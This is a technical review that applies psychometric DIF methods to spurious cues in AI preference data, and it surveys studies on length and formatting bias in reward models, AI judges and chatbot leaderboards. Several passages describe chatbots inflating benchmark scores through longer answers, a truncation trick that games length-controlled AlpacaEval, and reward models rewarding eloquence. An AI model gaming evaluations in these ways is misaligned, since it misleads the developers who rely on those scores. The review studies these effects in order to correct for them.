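One strongly biased question can make fair questions look biased in the opposite direction, because when people are matched on total score, their scores on the individual questions must add up to the same total in both groups. Hagquist and Andrich call this artificial DIF.

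Their example is a questionnaire about eight symptoms, such as headaches and trouble sleeping. In the initial analysis, five symptoms showed DIF. Among students with the same overall level of symptoms, girls reported more stomach aches, low mood and headaches, and boys reported more backaches and trouble sleeping. Hagquist and Andrich then gave the symptom with the largest DIF separate parameters for girls and boys, reran the analysis, and repeated these steps until no symptom showed DIF. Backaches and trouble sleeping did not need separate parameters, but irritability did, although it had shown no DIF at first. Girls reported more of each of the four symptoms that ended up with separate parameters. The estimated difference between the sexes in overall symptoms shrank by 38%.

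This result assumes that the other four symptoms are fair, because they became the anchor. But the example shows why an analyst shouldn't change all the flagged items at once.

Ratings of responses can have the same problem. Suppose that experts score responses on accuracy, clarity, relevance and completeness, and that they give long responses 0.8 points too many for completeness. Matching on the total score subtracts the average bias, 0.2, from each criterion. The bias in completeness then appears to be 0.6, and the experts seem to mark long responses down by 0.2 on the other three criteria. A developer might wrongly conclude that the experts distrust the accuracy of long responses.

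Purification is meant to solve this problem, and it did in Lee's simulations. When 20% of the questions had DIF, all in the same direction, Mantel–Haenszel wrongly flagged up to 13.8% of the fair questions. Purification reduced this to 4.6% and increased the detection of biased questions from 86.9% to 91.1%. Lee did not test purification when the groups also differed in ability.

Zwick and colleagues found that purification can do harm when biases run in both directions. For example, a test might have ten questions, with question 1 harder for the focal group by 0.9 in log-odds, questions 2 to 4 each easier by 0.3, and the rest fair. The biases add up to zero, so matching on the total score measures the bias of each question correctly. If the analyst removes question 1 from the matching score for exceeding the 0.43 threshold, the remaining questions favour the focal group by 0.1 on average.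 The six fair questions then look harder for the focal group by 0.1, and the three easier ones look easier by only 0.2. In a large sample, an analyst who relied on significance tests could then remove the fair questions too.

### Biased anchors in forced-choice tests

Plantz measured the harm from bad anchors in forced-choice questionnaires, where people rank statements within blocks of three. The simulated questionnaires had 20 or 40 blocks, and in 40–60% of them one statement was more attractive to one of the two groups. The free-baseline method held 20% or 30% of the blocks equal across the groups as anchors. In different versions of the analysis, none, half or all of these anchors contained DIF:

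| Anchor blocks with DIF | Fair blocks wrongly flagged | Blocks with DIF detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 55.6% |
| Half | 8.2% | 56.9% |
| All | 35.1% | 61.8% |

Some conditions gave much worse results than the averages. With ten traits, large DIF, 1,000 people per group and half of the anchors biased, the method wrongly flagged about 43% of fair blocks when the anchors made up 30% of the questionnaire. Larger samples made the problem worse. In one set of conditions where all the anchors were biased, doubling the size of each group from 500 to 1,000 people raised the false alarm rate from 35% to 65%.

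Biased anchors had an inconsistent effect on the detection of real DIF. Making all the anchors biased reduced detection from 99% to 74% in the five-trait test but raised it from 50% to 89% in the ten-trait test. Both results are for 500 people per group, large DIF in 40% of the blocks and the larger anchor set. The increase in the ten-trait test is hardly an improvement, because the method also flagged 35% of the fair blocks.

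The constrained-baseline method, which holds every block equal except the one under test, did better than using badly chosen anchors. In the five-trait test with 1,000 people per group, it detected at least 98% of blocks with DIF and wrongly flagged between 5.5% and 33% of fair ones.

These conditions may be harsher than those in practice. A reviewer of the study's plan, quoted in Montoya's *Developing differential item functioning (DIF) testing methods for use in forced-choice assessments* (2024), asked whether DIF of the simulated sizes was common in real applications. Plantz took the sizes from earlier simulations because nobody had examined how large DIF typically is in forced-choice tests. The direction of the result still seems reliable. Someone who compares experts' and crowd workers' preferences among chatbots should use outside evidence to choose the anchor chatbots, then check whether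 the conclusions change with different anchors.

### Effects that cancel or add up

Averaging across prompts can hide a strong cue. If annotators prefer longer answers to requests for advice (β = 0.5) and shorter answers to factual questions (β = −0.5), a dataset with equal numbers of each will have an overall β of about zero. If 70% of the prompts ask for advice, the overall β will be about 0.2, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. In either case, a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt may learn both biases.

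The analyst can look for cancellation by letting β vary with prompt type, response quality or annotator. Each comparison adds a test, so it is best to choose a few beforehand.

Shealy and Stout designed their method to test several questions together, because biases too small to detect in any one question can add up to a large effect on the total score. Their example is a mathematics test with many wordy problems, each slightly harder for people whose first language isn't English.

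Formatting could work in the same way. Suppose that bold text, headings, lists and emoji each have a β of 0.05, and that in each of 2,000 pairs, each feature appears in exactly one response, independently of the other features. Each coefficient will be only about 1.1 standard errors from zero. If the analyst instead tests the number of these features in each response, the coefficient will be about 2.2 standard errors from zero. Combining features only helps if they shift labels in the same direction.

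### Cues that occur together

Long responses often contain more lists, so an analyst may have trouble telling the two effects apart. The variance inflation factor measures how much the overlap costs:

VIF = 1/(1 − R²),

where R² is the share of variation in one cue that the other cues explain. If length and lists have a correlation of 0.9, the VIF is 5.3, and the standard errors are 2.3 times as large as they would be without the overlap. Neither cue may then be significant, even if the two together clearly affect the labels.

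Measurement error makes this worse because part of one cue's effect can be attributed to another. Suppose only lists affect preferences, with a β of 0.40 per standard deviation, and their correlation with length is 0.6. A program measures length perfectly but detects lists with a reliability of only 0.6. The regression will then estimate a β of about 0.20 for lists and 0.12 for length. In a large dataset both will be significant, and the developer will try to correct a preference for length that doesn't exist. The effects of cues such as flattery or vagueness are particularly likely to be misattributed to length, because these cues are hard to measure and length is easy.

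Dropping one of the cues doesn't solve the problem, because the analysis will attribute most of its effect to the cue that remains. A better solution is to collect data in which the cues vary separately, such as long responses without lists and short ones with them. In one set of simulated tests, Lee found that the other design features almost completely determined each test's precision, with a VIF of 77.5. Adding versions of the same tests adjusted to three chosen levels of precision lowered the VIF to 1.02.

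### Labels that are not independent

The usual standard errors assume that each label is a separate piece of evidence. If 500 annotators each supply 200 of the 100,000 labels in the earlier example, those labels partly reflect 500 people's personal habits. The variance grows by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of labels per annotator and r is the correlation between two labels from the same person. Even a correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 11, so the 100,000 labels contain about as much information as 9,100 independent ones. The win rate of 50.5% is then only about one standard error above 50%. More labels from the same people would hardly help. Their personal rates of choosing the longer response have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so the standard error can't fall below half a point without more annotators.

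The same applies to several responses from one chatbot, several pairs with the same prompt, and reward models that share training data. In earlier studies, for example, Zeinfeld and colleagues used 20 attempts by each chatbot, and HarmBench included clusters of models from the same developer.

One remedy is to resample whole annotators instead of single labels. The analyst draws 500 annotators at random with replacement, includes all the labels from each, estimates β, and repeats this many times to see how much the estimate varies. If both annotators and prompts recur, a model with separate random effects for annotators and prompts can account for both. With only six chatbots or five reward models, neither method can reliably estimate how others would behave.

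### How precision affects comparisons between methods

Researchers usually judge DIF methods by simulation, but the results depend on how precisely the simulated tests measure ability. Lee measured this precision with an index that runs from 0 to 1, like reliability. The index ranged from 0.515 to 0.930 across 25 ways of generating test questions typical of simulation studies. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about a method because one used more precise tests.

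Lee adjusted the discrimination of the questions to reach three chosen levels of precision and measured how often Mantel–Haenszel detected questions with DIF. The answer depended on what "the same amount of DIF" meant:

| DIF held constant as | Detected at precision 0.60 | At 0.75 | At 0.90 | 40-question tests compared with 20-question tests, at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A difference of 0.5 in difficulty | 42.9% | 62.0% | 86.9% | 25.0 points lower |
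| A difference of 0.5 in log-odds, leaving guessing aside | 87.7% | 81.4% | 63.4% | 4.3 points higher |

A difference in difficulty has a larger effect on answers when a question is more discriminating, so detection rises with precision in the first row. In the second row, the effect on log-odds stays the same and detection falls as precision rises, probably because highly discriminating questions leave fewer people with a real chance of either a right or a wrong answer. Longer tests reach the same precision with less discriminating questions, which explains why they do so badly in the first row.

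Anyone comparing methods for finding spurious cues would also have to choose whether to define the bias as a fixed number of points on the quality scale or as a fixed β in log-odds. This choice may change which method looks better.

### Checks for preference data

| Failure | Symptom in preference data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable quality ratings | The cue effect shrinks when more experts rate each response | Correct the ratings for unreliability, and try a range of plausible reliabilities |
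| Random labels | The better response never wins close to 100% of the time, however large its lead | Add a share of random labels to the model, or match within bands |
| Very large sample | Win rates close to 50% are highly significant | Compare the confidence interval with a minimum effect size chosen in advance |
| Many cues tested | Different cues are significant in different halves of the data | Use a stricter significance level, and retest flagged cues on new labels |
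| Artificial DIF | Long responses seem overrated on one criterion and underrated on all the others | Adjust one criterion at a time, starting with the largest effect |
| Biased anchors or harmful purification | The flagged items change with the anchors or after purification | Choose anchors on outside evidence, and compare results with and without purification |
| Opposite effects | The overall β is near zero but differs clearly between types of prompt | Let β vary with a few factors chosen in advance |
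| Many weak effects | Several related cues have small effects in the same direction, none of them significant | Test the cues together |
| Overlapping cues | A coefficient changes sharply when another cue enters the model | Calculate the VIF, and collect pairs in which the cues vary separately |
| Dependent labels | The result changes when a few annotators or chatbots drop out | Resample whole annotators, prompts or chatbots |

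## What analyses of preference data have found

No published study appears to have run a full DIF analysis on a preference dataset used to train a reward model. Several studies come close, though most had other aims. The first two, both from 2024, added cue terms to a comparison model to stop chatbots from climbing public rankings by writing longer answers.

### Adjusting chatbot rankings for length and style

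The AlpacaEval benchmark gives chatbots 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model, and a chatbot's score is its average win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this score was easy to manipulate. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard responses when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

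To correct the scores, they modelled the log-odds that the judge prefers chatbot m's response to baseline b's response on prompt x as

(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(length difference / SD) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x.

The θs are the overall strengths of the two models, γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt, and the ψs let difficulty matter more for one model than the other. φ_m is the cue coefficient for length, which is separate for each chatbot. The tanh function limits the influence of very large length differences, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two count as 0.96, and no difference, however large, counts as more than 1. Setting the length difference to zero gives a prediction of how often the chatbot would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's.

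After this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three instructions. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the p-value for the improvement was 0.07. Arena users may also like long answers, so closer agreement with them doesn't prove that the correction removed only bias.

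LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, soon applied the same idea to the users' votes. The model in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) has one strength for each chatbot and four cue terms. Each cue difference is relative, (c_i − c_j)/(c_i + c_j), which LMSYS then standardized. Before that step, responses of 500 and 520 tokens (pieces of words) differ by 0.02, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The cue coefficients, in log-odds, were:

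| Cue | Formatting cues only | All four cues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | not included | 0.249 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 |

When two chatbots are equally strong, a response one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time. Most of the apparent effect of lists disappeared after controlling for length, because long responses tend to contain more lists. After controlling for all four cues, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

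Both methods match responses mainly on the strength of the model that wrote them. This controls for differences between chatbots, but not for differences between one chatbot's good and bad responses. Suppose two chatbots are equally good on average, but on each prompt one or the other knows more, and its response is 100 words longer and better by 0.8 in log-odds. Even if voters ignore length, the longer response wins 69% of the time. Because the chatbots have equal strengths, the regression gives a β of 0.8 per hundred words, although the whole effect comes from quality.

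Dubois and colleagues found an extreme form of this problem when they tried to game their own method. They truncated GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except the few that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Every bad response was then short, so the regression attributed the losses to length. The true win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%. Even without deliberate truncation, a chatbot may well write shorter responses when it has less information to offer.

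LMSYS acknowledged that length may be correlated with quality, for example when a response to a reasoning question explains each step, and hoped to run randomized trials. Later leaderboards have mostly added more cues to the adjustment. Arena's *sentiment control* adjusts for positive tone, and Arena similarly warns that tone may be related to quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time.

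### French votes and AI judges

A much larger set of cues comes from Compar:IA, the French government's public site for comparing chatbots. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from the site, leaving out ties and measuring only the text users could see when they voted. Its fullest model covers 116 chatbots and 13 cues, including readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety (the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words).

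They also fitted the cues without the chatbots' strengths, which shows how much matching on the author matters. The figures are changes in the odds of winning per standard deviation of the cue:

| Cue | Without chatbot strengths | With chatbot strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +29.1% | +11.0% |
| Vocabulary variety | +32.3% | +16.8% |
| Average sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% |

Popular chatbots use more bold text and longer sentences, so much of the raw association reflects differences between chatbots. The remaining association is small. An 11% increase in the odds raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. Even the coefficient for vocabulary is only 0.16 in log-odds, well below 0.43, the threshold under which ETS considers DIF negligible. Yet adjusting for all the cues moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places in the ranking. The open model gpt-oss-120b fell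 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. A chatbot's habits affect nearly all of its comparisons, so a weak cue can change its rank substantially when many scores are close.

The coefficient for length, +8.3%, is harder to interpret because the model also includes the share of distinct words in the whole response. That share falls automatically as a response gets longer, so the length coefficient captures only part of length's association with winning.

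Some of the effects look like non-uniform DIF. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter responses but by only 6.3% among longer ones. Code blocks had no detectable effect overall (+0.8%), but they raised the odds by 13.1% on coding tasks and lowered them by 6.1% on writing tasks. Bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when users voted after one exchange and by 3.1% when they voted after several. Users choose whether to continue, so this last difference may reflect which conversations they prolong.

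If the cues only distorted the votes, removing their effects should bring the ranking closer to other measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the 38 chatbots on both lists, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for everything. The last drop has a 95% interval from −0.199 to +0.005, so it could be chance, and an index of technical skills doesn't measure how well a chatbot answers everyday questions in French. The comparison doesn't support the view that the adjusted ranking is more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that they can't separate bias from quality with their data, and they recommend publishing both rankings. They also couldn't account for several votes by the same person, because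 the data have no user identifiers.

When an AI model does the judging, the analyst can add a term for favouritism. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. Their model gives each chatbot a strength and adds terms for length, order and "affinity", the judge's extra preference for models from its own family. They report these coefficients:

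| Term | Coefficient | 95% interval | Chance of winning between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, per standard deviation | 0.163 | 0.058 to 0.268 | 54% for the longer response |
| Same family as the judge | 0.411 | none given | 60% for the judge's relative |
| First position | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | 46% for the first response |

The interval for position includes zero, but it isn't centred on the estimate. It would be if the upper end were −0.076, so the plus sign may be a misprint.

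The affinity estimate deserves more caution than its size suggests. If GPT-4 is the only judge, raising its affinity for GPT models and lowering those models' strengths by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data can't show whether GPT-4 favours GPT models or those models are simply better. The split would then depend on the fitting procedure's penalty on large coefficients. Judges from several families would solve the problem if at least one had no such favouritism. The length coefficient has the same weakness as those from the leaderboards, because the model again matches on the chatbot's overall strength.

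### Counting cues in labelled pairs

Studies of training data often begin by counting how many preferred and rejected responses contain each cue. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues did this for four datasets in *From Lists to Emojis* (2025). Among 49,865 pairs from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of preferred responses contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of rejected responses. Among 169,927 AlpacaEval pairs, judged by GPT-4, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Preferred responses were also longer, by 32 words in Chatbot Arena and 86 in AlpacaEval.

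Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preference for such features is usually stronger than people's, but their counts aren't matched on anything. Every AlpacaEval pair contains a response from a baseline model. If that model wins often and uses a lot of bold text, bold text will be common among preferred responses even if it doesn't affect the judge's choices. Matching can change the result. When Maia Polo and colleagues compared AI judges with Chatbot Arena users and matched on the judges' own scores, the judges favored bold text more than users did, but length less. The two studies used different judges and prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement.

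Zhang and colleagues also showed that a small amount of data can create a bias. They removed all lists from the training pairs, then tested the resulting reward model on 200 pairs of responses that differed only in list formatting. It chose the list 51% of the time. After they added training pairs in which the list always won, equal to 0.7% of the dataset, it chose the list 77.5% of the time. An overall imbalance too small to reach a typical DIF threshold could therefore still bias a reward model.

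The analyst usually has to think of the cues in advance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "more than 300 words", each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. A program runs each pattern on all the data and uses Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, to check whether the pattern is associated with the labels. A pattern is kept if it has an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and remains significant after correction for multiple tests, both in the first part of the data and in a part held back for checking.

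They applied the search to RewardBench 2, a set of preference data for testing reward models. It found patterns in five of the six subsets, and they differed widely from one subset to another:

| Subset | Pattern | More common among | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected responses | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected responses | 6.11 |
| Safety | Request for personal information, answered with a refusal phrase | Chosen responses | 161 |
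| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen responses | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen responses | 2.83 |
| Ties | Response much longer than the prompt | Rejected responses | 2.0 |
| Precise_IF | None of 95 candidates | | |

An odds ratio of 161 is enormous by the standards of exam questions, but the safety subset rewards models for refusing harmful requests, so a refusal phrase there is a sign of the right answer. The exact figure also means little, because almost every response with this pattern was chosen, and an odds ratio with so few counterexamples is very unstable. Similarly, the long responses in the Focus subset could have lost because they went off topic rather than because they were long.

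This is a DIF analysis that treats responses as test-takers and compares those with and without a cue, but it does not match them on quality, so its odds ratios combine impact and DIF. The search is still useful for choosing which cues to test properly, and the check on held-back data protects against chance findings.

A strong association in the data also doesn't show that a model will rely on the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on film reviews with a trained classifier. The search found patterns such as the words "stupid" or "excellent", with an average odds ratio of about 5. They then edited the patterns out of the reviews while keeping the overall sentiment. None of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect on the classifier's predictions. They did not run this test on a reward model.

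### Regressing reward scores on response features

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of reward models unrelated to Scale AI's leaderboard of the same name, comes closer to matching on quality. It examined 160,800 preference pairs that Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless, using GPT-4 Turbo to label every response for 19 features. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the preference labels were meant to record. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn by accident.

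They then explained each response's reward score by its features and a constant for its prompt:

r = α_prompt + Σ β_k f_k + error.

Here f_k is 1 if the response has feature k and 0 otherwise. Both responses in a pair share the same constant, so it drops out when one equation is subtracted from the other:

r_i − r_j = Σ β_k(f_ik − f_jk) + error.

This is the comparison model with several cues, except that the outcome is a gap between reward scores instead of a label. The features include helpfulness and harmlessness, so the coefficient for eloquence compares responses that GPT-4 put in the same categories on both.

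Revel and colleagues scored the responses with a reward model before and after it was trained on these pairs. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore shifted the reward towards one of its intended targets, but eloquent responses still earned extra points.

Some of those points may reflect quality. Two responses can both be labeled helpful when one is far more helpful than the other, and if the better one is usually more eloquent, the regression attributes the difference in quality to eloquence. GPT-4's labels also contain errors, which leave more differences in quality unmatched. And since the regression is fitted to reward scores, it measures what the reward model learned, not what influenced the annotators.

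After training, the reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs where both versions agreed with it, but in only 34% of the pairs where both versions disagreed with it. Some of the labels in the second group were probably wrong or close calls, so an analyst who used this dataset to test for DIF would need to allow for noisy labels.

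### Comparing people with reward models on rewritten responses

Bharadwaj and colleagues made the most direct comparison of people and reward models, using counterfactual pairs. A language model rewrote a response to add a cue, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove the cue. They compared these two versions with each other instead of with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue, and the majority decided. Four reward models scored the same kind of pairs.

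| Cue | People chose the version with more of it | Reward models chose it | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 1.09 |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 1.23 |
| List structure | about 90% | 89.5% | about 0 |

With people as one group and reward models as the other, the gaps for length and jargon are DIF that ETS would classify as large. The gaps are somewhat exaggerated, because a majority vote is more one-sided than the individual votes behind it. If each person chose the longer version 39% of the time, the majority of three would choose it about 34% of the time. Using the 39% figure, the gap for length is about 0.86. Each human figure also comes from fewer than 100 pairs after ties, so the human figure for length could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 44%.

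These differences are consistent with the average correlations between cues and choices, −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People may have objected to padding, since the instruction was to make a response longer and change nothing else, which tends to produce it. The negative figure therefore doesn't mean that annotators dislike long responses in ordinary data, where the extra words often carry information.

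The result for lists helps explain why annotators chose the response with a list in 65.5% of the training pairs where only one response had one. People also chose the more structured version of the same content about 90% of the time, which suggests that some of the annotators' choices were due to the formatting itself. Whether formatting is a spurious cue depends on whether a clear layout is part of quality.

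Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on additional pairs. In these, the chosen response was unchanged, and a language model had added the cue to the rejected one. The share of test pairs on which the reward models disagreed with people, which they call miscalibration, fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. The average hides large differences between cues:

| Cue | Change in disagreement, in percentage points | 95% interval |
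|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| List structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly more than chance. Before retraining, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, so training them to avoid these cues had no obvious benefit.

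### What a full DIF analysis would need

The studies differ most in how they make responses comparable:

| Study | Matches on | Tests | Leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | Chatbot's strength and prompt difficulty | Length, in an AI judge's choices | Better content in a chatbot's longer responses |
| LMSYS | Chatbot's strength | Length and formatting, in users' votes | The same |
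| Zilinskas and colleagues | Chatbot's strength | 13 cues, in users' votes | The same, and repeat votes by one user |
| Katoch and colleagues | Chatbot's strength | Length, order and affinity, in an AI judge's choices | The same, and the true strength of the judge's relatives |
| Zhang and colleagues (counts) | Nothing | Length and six other features, in human and AI labels | All differences in quality |
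| Ravuru and Srivastava | Nothing | Patterns proposed by a language model, in benchmark labels | All differences in quality |
| Revel and colleagues | Prompt, and AI labels for helpfulness and harmlessness | 17 features, in reward scores | Finer differences in quality |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Content, by rewriting | Five cues, in choices by people and reward models | Changes in quality caused by rewriting |

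None of these analyses matches responses on a separate measure of quality and then tests whether a cue still predicts ordinary preference labels. The analysis by Maia Polo and colleagues comes close, but it matches responses on an AI judge's score in order to study the judge.

The closest work that uses DIF methods by name is Zheng and Yang's search for benchmark questions that favour one family of language models. They called a question's DIF stable only if it was among the largest 20% in each of two separate halves of the data. An analyst could apply a similar check to preference data by looking for cues in the labels of half the annotators and confirming them in the other half.

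The statistics for a full analysis already exist. Experts would rate each response on its own, without seeing the preference labels. The analyst would then fit the three models from logistic regression, adapted to pairs:

- M0: τ₁(s_i − s_j)
- M1: τ₁(s_i − s_j) + β(c_i − c_j)
- M2: τ₁(s_i − s_j) + β(c_i − c_j) + δ|s_i − s_j|(c_i − c_j)

Here s is the expert rating. A better fit for M1 than for M0 would be evidence of uniform DIF, and a better fit for M2 than for M1 would show that the cue's effect depends on how much the responses differ in quality. The last term uses the absolute value of the rating gap, so swapping the two responses reverses the prediction.

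If each pair has one long and one short response, about 800 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a β of 0.2, which means the longer of two equally good responses wins 55% of the time. Two experts would rate each response so that the reliability of the ratings can be estimated, for a total of 3,200 ratings.

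## When a flagged cue is spurious and when it is part of quality

Suppose a DIF analysis of preference labels gives a β of 0.2 for length. This means annotators tend to choose the longer of two responses that experts rated equally. They may be reacting to length itself, or to something useful in the longer responses that the experts' ratings missed. Both would produce the same β, so the analyst needs other evidence to decide whether length is a spurious cue.

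### A second attribute behind the flag

The usual explanation of DIF is that a question measures a second attribute as well as the intended one. Several psychometricians, including Ackerman, Shealy and Stout, developed this account between 1988 and 1993. Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, restate it with a model of two abilities. In simplified form,

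log-odds(right) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d.

Here θ₁ is the ability the test is meant to measure, such as mathematics, θ₂ is another ability, such as reading, and d is how easy the question is. The numbers a₁ and a₂ describe how strongly the question depends on each ability, and they are the same for both groups. DIF arises if and only if a₂ is not zero and the groups differ in θ₂ among people with the same θ₁. Ackerman and Ma describe a mathematics test with story problems written at a fourth-grade reading level. Some fourth graders can't read at that level, so their results depend on both reading and mathematics. The results of fifth graders who read well enough depend mainly on mathematics.

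The same thing can happen with preference labels. Suppose that the experts rated only accuracy, that each point of completeness adds 0.5 to a response's log-odds of winning, and that long responses are 0.4 points more complete than equally accurate short ones. The analysis will give a β of 0.2 even if annotators ignore length. If an impression of effort replaced completeness in this example, β would still be 0.2. But completeness is an intended dimension of quality, while the impression of effort, which the annotators' instructions don't mention, is a nuisance dimension.

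Shealy and Stout define test bias as the effect of a quantity that differs between groups and isn't the one the test "was designed to measure". What a test was designed to measure depends on its makers' intentions, which can't be calculated from the answers.

Statistics can still help identify the second attribute. Roussos and Stout (1996), in *A multidimensionality-based DIF analysis paradigm*, recommended forming hypotheses about which attribute several questions share, then testing those questions together. For length, an analyst could separate the pairs in which the longer response adds relevant facts from those in which it adds only general remarks. A β that is large in the first set and close to zero in the second would suggest that the second attribute is completeness. The analyst could also match responses on expert ratings of both accuracy and completeness, much as Stewart and colleagues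 matched language models on separate scores for different kinds of HarmBench prompts.

DIF may also arise without a second attribute. In *Does DIF signal a lack of essential unidimensionality?*, Ningying Wu objects that researchers often attribute DIF to an extra dimension without evidence that one exists, even though other explanations would fit. Ackerman and Ma themselves point out that two groups with the same abilities can show DIF if they approach a problem differently.

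In *Different Kinds of DIF*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden illustrate DIF without a second attribute using an imagined questionnaire that measures height with statements such as "I would do well on a basketball team". Women agree with this statement more often than men of the same height, because each person imagines a team of their own sex. The statement therefore shows DIF, even though it measures only height. Men and women who are equally tall for their sex are equally likely to agree. Borsboom and colleagues argue that the questionnaire's author should keep the statement and analyse it on this relative scale.

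Expert ratings could work in the same way, if experts give a short answer high marks because it is good for its length. Suppose long responses are better by 0.5 standard deviations on average, but experts compare each response only with others of similar length. A long and a short response with the same rating then differ in quality by 0.5 standard deviations. If each standard deviation adds 1.3 to the log-odds of winning, the analysis will give a β of 0.65 for annotators who ignore length.

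### Words that predict DIF in school tests

Test developers have far more experience than AI developers in trying to explain why items are flagged. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, used 42,180 questions from American school tests in English and mathematics. They trained a language model to predict each question's DIF from its text, then used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the words that contributed to it. They repeated this for eight pairs of groups, such as girls and boys, or English learners and other pupils. The predictions explained 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF.

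Many of the most influential words came from the subjects the tests were meant to cover. "Summarize", "narrator" and "evidence" favoured girls, while "rounded", "growth" and "decay" favoured boys. Maeda and Lu conclude that most of the words associated with DIF seemed to reflect content in the tests' specifications, which would be no reason to remove the questions. They think this may explain why expert reviewers so often fail to agree on what is wrong with flagged questions.

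Matching on the total score may also explain why only one side of a difference in two groups' strengths attracts attention. Suppose that writing questions make up a fifth of an English test, and that girls do better on them by 0.6 in log-odds than boys who are equally good at everything else. Matching on the total score subtracts the average advantage, 0.12, from every question. The writing questions then favour girls by 0.48, above the lower ETS boundary of 0.43, while the other questions favour boys by only 0.12. The analyst therefore notices the writing questions but not that the two groups have different strengths.

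Other words looked more like nuisances. First names such as "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" tended to favour White pupils, and in one question the phrase "dog walks" favoured pupils without disabilities. Some influential words, such as "a" and "two", had no plausible interpretation. Maeda and Lu judged the words by reading them and did not test whether changing them changed the DIF. They warn that deleting the phrase "read the following story" might not change the DIF if one group is better at reading stories.

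Their conclusion probably applies only partly to preference data. The question writers had followed guidelines for avoiding bias. Without a comparable review, a larger share of the cues that predict preference labels could be spurious. But the warning about single words applies equally well. The phrase "step by step" may predict a win because the response shows its reasoning, and deleting the phrase would leave that reasoning in place.

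### Length and information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to identify the attribute behind length by dividing a response's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, roughly the amount of content in the response that the instruction doesn't already determine. They assume that quality rises with the sum of the two.

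To test this, they had GPT-4 answer instructions in different styles and used GPT-4 as the judge. Each styled response competed with GPT-4's ordinary response, so a style that made no difference would win 50% of the time:

| What they changed | How they changed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length, with the same information | Repeated the ordinary response three times | Won less than 50% |
| Desirability, with similar information | Asked for biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or rambling responses | Won far less than 50% |
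| Desirability, with similar information | Asked for relevant or logical responses | Won more than 50% |
| Information | Asked for detailed or concise responses | Detailed responses won most often, concise ones least often |

The repeated response is the most informative case because it is three times as long and contains nothing new. A judge that simply rewarded length would have preferred it. However, repetition is such an obvious fault that the judge could have penalized it and still mildly preferred longer responses in normal cases. The test with detailed and concise responses can't show whether the judge prefers length or detail, since asking for more detail also produces more words. These results all describe a single AI judge from 2023, and human annotators may behave differently.

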